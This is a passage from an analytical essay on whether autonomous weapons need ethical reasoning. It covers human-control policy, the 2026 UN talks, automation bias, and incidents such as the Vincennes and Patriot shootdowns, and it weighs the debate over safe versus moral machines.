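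The interviewees said that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. Elly's operator would always rather lose a robot than a person, though he preferred to keep one he knew because each had its own quirks and he would have to learn a new one. But in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013), a University of Washington news release, Carpenter warned that an operator with feelings for a robot might hesitate to use it. Her interviews can't rule that out, because she had a small sample and relied on what people said about their own decisions, and bomb technicians have professional reasons to say that sentiment never affects their work.

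The interviews are evidence about the operators and give no reason to think the robots were agents. The names operators gave the robots came from long days together, loneliness and jokes. A Marine told Carpenter that a robot takes on its operator's personality after a while, and that you could tell who was at the controls from how the robot worked. If people can see a personality in a machine that someone else is steering, a soldier's feeling that a more independent robot "knows what it's doing" is poor evidence that it does.

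## Whether people can keep the decision

Even if some weapons already make life-and-death decisions, it doesn't follow that anyone should teach them ethics. Armies could return those decisions to people instead. On this view, moral judgement belongs to people, and if a weapon leaves nobody time to judge, its owners should redesign it or not use it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. The philosopher Peter Asaro applied a similar idea to war in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He held that the laws of war assume a human being who judges each case, and that states should therefore forbid machines to start a lethal attack on their own.

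The second premise, that people cannot make all of these decisions, challenges this view. "Cannot" covers two problems. Sometimes nobody can act because the attack is over in seconds or an enemy has cut the link to the machine. At other times, a person has the final say but agrees with whatever the machine proposes. Governments have mostly argued about how much human control to require, which assumes that such control is possible and useful.

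### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the UN's experts in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

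The directive mostly imposes procedures. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Among other things, they check that testers have tried it in realistic conditions and that trained operators can understand its controls. The weapon should also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Weapons that defend a ship or a base against sudden attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target only objects, so a new version of Phalanx would not need the review. The 2012 version also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from choosing a target that no operator has selected if it loses its link, for example because of jamming. A drone could then keep following a truck its operator had marked, but could not start looking for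 another one.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. The review is hard to judge because, when Breaking Defense wrote about it, no weapon seemed to have ever gone through it. The publication reasoned that either no programme had met the conditions for a review or every programme that did had received a waiver.

The directive allows for failures even when a human is present. Its 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error and "human-machine interaction failures" among the things that can make a weapon attack the wrong target, alongside faulty code and enemy hacking. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) also stresses that the people who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

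On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*) within 90 days (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). Some Democrats in Congress feared that the aim was to weaken safety protocols and human input (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Five days after the memorandum, the Senate's armed services committee approved a draft law that would specify some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and switch to manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target (Liang, 2026). The draft would also forbid letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Its passage through Congress was uncertain,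 and the House version left much more to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed forces' drone programmes. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. If each operator has to supervise more of these weapons, each weapon will get less attention.

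### The Red Cross and "meaningful human control"

Critics of the American approach usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but it doesn't specify what the person must know or do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The first condition fits well with the case for ethical machines, since a weapon that held fire when it detected a school bus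 would be responding to its operator's moral reasons. The phrase "human control" therefore doesn't by itself rule out putting ethics into the machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the Geneva Conventions, made more concrete proposals in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to ban the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the kinds of target, how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate, and the situations in which armies may use it, for example only where there are no civilians. It would also require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

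The Red Cross proposals draw fairly clear lines among weapons already in use. Phalanx would be acceptable because it shoots at missiles and its crew is on the same ship. The Harpy might be acceptable if its operators kept it to a small area for a short time, because it attacks military radars, which are military objects by nature. The drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar would be illegal however good their software was. So would a drone sent to find a propane tank at a petrol station, because a propane tank is not military by nature. A Super aEgis II sentry gun could keep its cameras but not its unsupervised setting. The proposals rely as much as possible on decisions people can make in advance, so they do not depend on someone watching every shot.

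### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November, and the International Committee of the Red Cross urged delegates in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control while they still could. The conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

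The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate" an instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States won't decide whether the text will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting ends, Jurist reports. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block either.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. Under the text on the screen at about two o'clock, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions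 had been removed.

Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two European diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side, which argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, adds that in October France and Germany had joined 50 states in calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. At the conference, France suggested a document with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

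China's position has been less clear. In 2018 it told the UN experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody can switch off once started, so the ban would have covered almost nothing.

Most states want rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument during the conference, though Jurist notes that this figure includes states merely open to negotiating one. Several leading makers of these weapons were among the states that resisted, and a treaty without them would not bind the armies that matter most.

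The United States and China also made statements about human control that month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even a firm promise to keep humans involved would be weak, because a person can be involved in a decision without really influencing it.

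### Seconds to act

Missile defence is the clearest case for the second premise. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the radar stands 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, then reaches the ship in about 90 seconds, and a supersonic one travelling at 850 metres a second reaches it in about 33 seconds.

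Phalanx, the last line of defence, is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second and is effective to about a kilometre and a half. The slower missile crosses that distance in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. An officer might need ten seconds to read the screen, rule out a mistake and press a button. The margins are similar on land, where people in the Israeli town of Sderot have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after the alarm for a rocket from Gaza.

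Sailors can die when a crew does not hand over the decision to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but nobody had switched it to automatic. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

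Automatic fire has its own dangers. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

So no person can decide whether to fire each burst. But the crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and at sea that is a fairly good substitute. Almost nothing that flies at a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound is carrying passengers. The moral question of whether to destroy such an object has the same answer every time, so the crew can settle it in advance. The gun then has to detect whether the object is really there.

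### USS Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis can fire without human approval, but on the morning of 3 July 1988 people were making the decisions. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died, 66 of them children.

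Aegis tracked the airliner and recorded it climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. They broadcast ten warnings, but seven went out on a military frequency that an airliner had no reason to monitor. Captain Will Rogers, who knew what had happened to the Stark, authorised the shot.

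The US Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had performed as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part in the crew's error. The crew expected an attack and read their screens accordingly. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The displays made matters worse by making it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. During a gun battle, an operator had to read the aircraft's altitude from a small screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading. The inquiry recommended changing how the system showed altitude.

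This case is awkward for the view that keeping a person in charge prevents such deaths. Human approval worked as intended, and the captain knew he had the authority to decide, but he was badly informed about the aircraft. The case is nearly as awkward for the second premise. The crew had minutes rather than seconds, and another American ship in the area, the frigate USS Sides, had the same aircraft on radar. Its commander, David Carlson, concluded that it was not a threat.

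### Patriot in Iraq

In the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software, using its speed and flight path, classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and British investigators thought its transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad for the threats in Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training and the battery's working alone, without communications that might have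 given it a wider picture of the airspace.

On 2 April another battery's software produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, reconstructs what followed in *Army of None* (2018). The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was set to fire automatically, so this was enough to launch the missiles. They hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. A machine did select and engage a target without anyone intending the shot, although people had chosen the automatic setting and one of them had forgotten or never realised what it meant.

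In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. That made sense for a war in which dozens of enemy missiles might arrive together. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the enemy made nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. Patriot therefore had the same problem with false alarms as a sentry gun on a quiet border. The board recommended giving operators more control.

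### The South African gun

Wallach and Allen cited the third accident when they judged it too late to keep dangerous weapons away from robots. On 12 October 2007 the South African army was holding a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, in the north of the country, with the Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun that a computer can aim. One gun swung outside its assigned firing arc and fired a burst of explosive shells into the positions beside it. Nine soldiers died within moments, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

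The first press reports blamed the computer, and the accident became famous as a case of a robot cannon turning on its crew. But in January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, said the army's board of inquiry had found that a small pin had sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and motor drive, and the barrels had swung round uncontrolled. The manufacturer did not accept responsibility.

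On those findings, the gun malfunctioned and did not choose to shoot the soldiers, so there was no decision for an operator to keep. A solid metal stop at each end of the firing arc might have saved all nine.

### Automation bias

Patriot's crews had the right to overrule the machine but did not use it well. Psychologists call the general tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies "automation bias". Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges, and gave some of them a computer that warned of problems. When the computer missed a problem that was plain on the gauges, the students using it noticed about 59% of the time, against 97% for those without one. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65% followed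 the recommendation. The computer was right most of the time, which contributed to these errors.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn looked for the same bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and how hard the pictures were, and they measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience using it.

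People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Difficult pictures and confident descriptions of the adviser also affected how readily people changed their minds.

The second group is worrying because a conscript with two weeks' training on a targeting system may belong to it. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and no lives depended on their answers. A professional who has seen the software make obvious mistakes may behave differently, and so may one who is exhausted and under fire. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge changes how people treat a machine's advice, but weaker evidence of how often a trained crew would accept a bad target.

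### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation about human control in a real war concerns Israel's targeting software in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its use even after an internal check found it wrong in about 10% of cases.

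According to the investigation, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers also described allowing the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of the laws of war and the army's orders.

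These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can require an independent examination, and tired officers in a hurry can still spend only twenty seconds on it. Whether the software counts as AI makes no difference to the person on the list. Outsiders cannot test what the officers said, but there were six of them, and the army's answer was mostly about rules, not how long a check took.

If the officers are right, human approval did very little to catch mistakes. Twenty seconds is enough to hear that a voice is male, but being male is almost no evidence that someone is a fighter. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake, and this check would have removed only the women and children among them.

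Yet the case does little to show that people *cannot* make such decisions. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At twenty minutes each it would take about 12,300 hours, which a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish in just over two weeks. Decisions about the people on the list did not have to be made within seconds, as they do when a missile is about to hit a ship. Slower checks would have had military drawbacks, because the army would have had fewer targets in October and some militants would have moved before anyone approved the attack. But the short checks the officers described were still a choice about how much care to take.

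### Better supervisors

Weak human supervision can be strengthened, as the US Navy tried to do after the Vincennes. It funded a long research programme on decisions under stress, which tested displays that showed the evidence for and against a threat so that officers didn't have to assemble it in their heads. Scharre thinks the navy's habits with Aegis are better than the army's were with Patriot. A ship's captain and crew decide before a mission which automatic responses to allow and against which threats, so they know what the system will do when someone turns the key. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootings, put much of the blame on crews who had learned a drill but not when to doubt the machine.

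Researchers disagree about how much training can achieve. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn, unless long experience with a technology helps more than warnings about its dangers. Changing the task may work better than warning people. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people relied less on bad advice from an AI system when the interface made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the computer's. Participants liked these designs least, and officers with many targets to review would probably dislike them more.

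No interface can help an officer who has no independent evidence. If everything on the screen comes from the software that proposed the target, the officer cannot discover by thinking harder that, for example, the targeted man's phone used to belong to someone else. Training also cannot help an officer who needs a minute to decide but has only five seconds.

### Tighter limits

A different remedy is to accept that people supervise badly and to use the weapons only where that matters less. Most of the Red Cross proposals rest on this idea. An army might allow automatic fire only at sea, only against objects moving faster than any airliner, or only for the ten minutes of an expected attack. Such a limit would have helped in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's air force never took off during the invasion, so the American army could have kept Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles and required outside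 confirmation before firing at anything else. That would have saved the Tornado's crew with little loss of protection, but not Nathan White, because the soldiers who killed him thought they were firing at a ballistic missile.

People can set limits in advance, with time to think and legal advice. An inspector can later check whether a weapon stayed inside its area much more easily than whether an officer really concentrated. But limits can rule out militarily useful attacks. A Ukrainian commander whose links keep failing can keep his drones off any road that civilians use, but then enemy fuel gets through. Limits also work only for armies willing to observe them. The operators who reportedly sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had set its permitted attack area around the station.

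### Ethics in the machine

If people supervise badly, the remaining response is that perhaps the weapon should check its own targets against ethical considerations and refuse those that fail. The argument for ethical machines depends on this response.

The Vincennes incident is the best case for an ethical program. Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code, and a program that warned against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, a few miles from a commercial air route, might have made Captain Rogers stop, even if it had no understanding of why killing passengers is wrong. But a display flashing "climbing, civilian code" would have given the crew nearly all of the useful information, and so could have provided most of the same benefit. An ethical program has a real advantage over a display only if it can block the shot when the crew ignores its warning, and the crew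 would then need a way to overrule it if it mistook a fighter for an airliner.

A program that reasoned about ethics would have done less in the other cases. Patriot's software labelled the Tornado a missile, and even perfect ethical reasoning would have allowed the crew to shoot down an incoming missile. No program could have fixed a sheared pin. In Gaza, the officers say, the army had decided how many civilian deaths it would accept for each militant and how many errors it would tolerate. A machine given those figures would have applied them. Stricter figures might have saved many lives, but only if the people who chose the software had wanted them.

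Automation bias also applies to the ethical program. An officer who sees "lawful target" beside a name will probably check the target less carefully than one who sees only the name, and the better the program's record, the less carefully he will check. The loss of care may be worth it if the program is right more often than he is. If the program is only about as accurate as he is, the army will have something closer to one imperfect check than two.

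The second premise now applies only to a weapon that has lost its link in a place where some targets are lawful and some are not. The drone above a Ukrainian supply road becomes such a weapon when the jamming starts. Even a well-trained supervisor can't reach it, and the strictest limit would send it into an empty field. An army can keep the decision with people by accepting the loss of the drone. Otherwise, it has to rely on whatever its engineers have built into the drone.

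## Whether safe design is enough

A drone that loses its link over a supply road may have only ordinary safeguards, such as a map of where it may fly and a rule for abandoning an attack. The third premise is that such safeguards are not an acceptable way to settle life-and-death decisions, so the drone also needs some ability to weigh ethical considerations.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents all fail, and that anyone who wants safe machines should call them "safe robots". They also propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues each replied separately and often disagreed with one another. The fullest reply is Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* (2021).

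Both sides mostly use civilian examples, such as lifts, driverless cars and robots that care for old people. Four of the disputed reasons for making machines ethical also matter for weapons: that ethical machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that complex machines need ethics because nobody can predict their behaviour, and that ethical machines could refuse immoral orders.

### Inevitability

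Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' main reply to the argument from inevitability, illustrated earlier by bomb-disposal robots, is that a machine can work in a dangerous place without having a moral role. They add that the argument would apply to far too many machines. If every machine that could harm someone needed ethics, kettles would need ethics too, and so would a fridge whose internet connection lets a hacker steal its owner's data.

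Formosa and Ryan agree that household appliances don't need ethics, but they think some other dangerous machines do. They also concede that the inevitability of something is at most a reason not to bother opposing it, not a reason in favour of it.

Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, has a better reply. He argues that fully automating a task gives the machine a moral role if the task requires moral judgement when a person does it. This provides the test of a moral role that van Wynsberghe and Robbins left out. A soldier needs moral judgement to decide whether to shoot someone, so an army that fully automates the decision can't claim that its weapon has no moral role.

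But the army doesn't have to automate it. Fossa accepts that people could forbid such automation, though he thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. He wrote in 2019 that only a handful of laboratory prototypes of such agents existed.

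A 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly notes the criticism that those who claim inevitability overlook what laws and public resistance can do. They cite prohibitions on lethal autonomous weapons, but no treaty prohibits those yet. Blinding lasers would have been a better example, since states agreed to ban them in 1995, before they were in wide use. Inevitability is therefore not a sound reason for building ethical weapons, but Fossa is still right that if an army automates the decision to kill, it has automated a moral decision.

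### Lawnmowers, lifts and weapons

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who holds that "the only way to minimize human harm" is to build morally competent robots. They reply that people prevent harm from ordinary machines through design or by limiting where they use them, and that nobody has suggested making those machines morally competent. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries.

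A lawnmower is safe if it cuts the grass without cutting anyone, and these two aims rarely conflict. But a weapon is meant to harm some people while sparing others, and one that could not hurt anyone would be useless, so the word "safe" is ambiguous when applied to weapons.

A safe weapon might be one that doesn't injure the soldiers who store, carry and fire it, or one that reliably hits whatever its operator aims at. An engineer can meet both standards without any view about whom the weapon may kill, and a missile that meets them could still destroy a hospital. A safe weapon might also be one that harms only the people it is permissible to harm. To build that, someone has to decide who those people are, how much certainty is required before the weapon fires, and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable.

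The comparison with lifts fails for this last meaning of "safe". A lift door reopens for anyone who gets in its way, so its sensor only has to detect that something is there. A weapon's sensor may detect a soldier, a prisoner or a farmer, and telling them apart is harder than detecting them. Engineers can't make a weapon safe in this sense without taking a moral position on who deserves protection.

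But they can take that position in advance and build it in as a fixed rule. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, illustrates this with a cash machine, also one of Moor's examples. Its programmers turned a principle of honesty into rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Rosas thinks this is enough wherever a machine deals with a limited range of facts and a manageable set of moral rules. A missile programmed to home in only on military radars is a similar case.

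Because "safe" is ambiguous, the comparison with lawnmowers and lifts fails. The ambiguity shows that somebody must reason about ethics, but not that the weapons must. The argument from preventing harm holds only where no fixed rule would be good enough.

### Formosa and Ryan's test

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy and describe three kinds of cases in which safety is not enough.

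1. *Doing nothing allows harm.* A robot built only for safety won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
2. *One person's safety conflicts with another's.* A driverless car that can't stop in time may have to hit either one person or several.
3. *Safety conflicts with another value.* A care robot may have a patient who refuses medicine. Insisting is the safest course, but it ignores the patient's right to choose.

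Even in these cases, a machine may need ethical reasoning only if passing the judgement to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unsuitable.

The second case draws on a dispute about one of Winfield's experiments, in which a virtual guard robot tried to stop other figures from falling into a hole but couldn't save them all. Critics said the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone and will have to choose whom to save.

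They don't work through military machines one by one, but the test can be applied to them:

| Machine | Could doing nothing allow harm? | One person's safety against another's? | Safety against another value? | Can a person decide? | Ethical reasoning needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun | Yes, an attacker may kill the guards | Yes, the guards' against a possible defector's | Yes, a refugee's safety against control of the border | Usually, with minutes to spare | No, on ordinary guard duty |
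| Remotely piloted aircraft | Yes, troops below may need the strike | Yes, the troops' against bystanders' | Yes, bystanders' safety against military advantage | Yes, the crew and commander do | No |
| Drone that has lost its link | Yes, enemy supplies may get through | Yes, soldiers' against bystanders' | Yes, bystanders' safety against military advantage | Only before the link fails | Perhaps, unless it abandons the attack |
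| Missile-defence gun at sea | Yes, the missile may hit the ship | Rarely | Rarely | Not for each shot, but the crew chooses when to use automatic fire | No, though the test leaves this open |
| Bomb-disposal robot | Yes, the bomb may go off | Yes, the technician's against residents' | Sometimes, safety against reopening a road | Yes, the technicians do | No |

All five machines meet the first condition, because in war someone may die whenever a machine does nothing. The three conditions therefore do little to distinguish one military machine from another. The distinctions they do draw depend mostly on whether a person can decide, so the third premise relies heavily on the second. With a remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper, people make the ethical decisions and the software only has to fly well. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a "safe autopilot" as an example of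 an implicit ethical agent, and the Reaper needs to be little more than that.

The test is too broad because it can include machines that have nothing to reason about. Under the test, the missile-defence gun may need ethical reasoning, because sailors may die if it does nothing and nobody can approve each burst in time. A car's airbag may need it for the same reasons, since it has to inflate in a fraction of a second. Yet for each machine, the right response is nearly always the same. The test should also require that the right response varies from case to case in ways nobody can write down beforehand, which is close to what Rosas says about limited domains.

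The words "too inefficient" are also dangerous in a military setting, because an army could describe almost any human check that way. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent twenty seconds on each name might have said the same about spending twenty minutes. For a decision to kill, it seems better to count only cases where a person can't decide in time, and to exclude those where the army created the hurry.

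### A drone on its own

The drone without a link is the only serious candidate left. An operator may have picked out the truck beforehand, but the scene can change in the final stage of an attack. For example, a minibus full of villagers might pull up beside the truck. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, cites reports that some Ukrainian loitering munitions act without human approval during this stage.

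Formosa and Ryan's main example is a driverless car in an emergency. As with the drone, nobody can step in, but a car that is about to crash may have no harmless option, whereas a drone can usually dive into an empty field. Fossa considers programming machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral judgement, and objects that this would make them less appealing. An attack drone that froze would lose one cheap aircraft and miss one truck. Freezing would also fit the legal rule that attackers must presume a person is a civilian when in doubt.

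Still, the truck may be carrying shells that will kill the drone owner's soldiers the next day. Engineers could program the drone to abandon an attack whenever another vehicle comes within thirty metres. That would save the villagers, but the drone would abandon many attacks on busy roads, and enemy drivers would soon learn to travel beside civilians. An army that sometimes wanted to strike anyway would need the drone to compare the value of the truck with the likely harm to the people around it, and a fixed distance is a poor substitute for that judgement.

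Formosa and Ryan think a machine needs little ethical reasoning to count as an explicit ethical agent. Their example is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because it is programmed to maximise happiness. They consider this car an explicit ethical agent, though a very simplistic one. By that standard, a drone that counted the people near a truck and compared the number with a limit set by its commander might also qualify. Yet van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call the same drone a safe weapon. Formosa and Ryan admit that the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear in some cases, and Ben Byford, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks the argument about safety and morality is over "semantics".

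Byford has a point about a drone that only counts people. More is at stake if the limit doesn't fit the case. Suppose the commander set the limit with supply trucks in mind, and the drone finds a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. A drone with only the fixed limit would turn away if too many people were nearby, however many the rockets were about to kill. To do better, it would have to recognise why the limit was there and when there was good reason to exceed it. A drone that could do this would be much closer to what Moor meant by an explicit ethical agent, and much harder to test.

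### Restricting the setting

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the argument from complexity by saying that people can restrict where unpredictable machines work. Even the designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its moves, but this was harmless because it could only play Go.

Robbins (2019) develops this reply in *AI and the path to envelopment*. "Envelopment" means building a suitable environment around a machine so that it can do its job despite its limited abilities. A dishwasher, for instance, is a robot in a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would have to cope with children, pets and objects that look like plates, such as a tablet computer. To envelop a machine, Robbins says, people need to know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its function and its boundaries, but not how it reaches its decisions. He applies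 this to a machine that can fire bullets, which he thinks may be acceptable if it fires only when a user tells it to and stays in a bulletproof room.

Formosa and Ryan object that such restrictions can cost lives. If driverless cars had to stay in special zones, people everywhere else would still face more dangerous human drivers. An animal might still get into a zone, or one car might break down in front of another. They include military robots among the machines that nobody can put barricades around. Winfield doesn't accept complexity as a special reason for ethical machines, because the real world is unpredictable and that makes every robot in it unpredictable.

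Armies can restrict some weapons quite well, such as guns that defend ships at sea. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Disarmament in Times of War* (2024), the roboticist Ryan Gariepy says that machines have long made life-and-death decisions, to some degree, in areas without civilians. He objects on moral grounds to machines that work around civilians and have to judge collateral damage or proportionate force.

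The review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that lifts are in effect robot trains, yet they never face the dilemma of whether to run over one person or several, because their enclosed tracks rule it out. Military boundaries usually don't keep people out in this way. The boundary on a drone's map confines only the drone, and a family fleeing the fighting can walk straight across it. The restriction is therefore only as good as the commander's knowledge of who is inside, which gets worse with time. A valley that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by dusk. This is a good reason to keep missions short, but short missions don't help on a road that soldiers and civilians use all day.

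Robbins would probably say that the drone should not fly there, because he thinks it is unethical to use a machine if the envelope it needs is too hard to build. Formosa and Ryan's objection about lost lives is weaker for weapons than for cars. Restricting a weapon can lead to soldiers' deaths, but whether a weapon that can go anywhere saves lives overall depends on who owns it and what they do with it.

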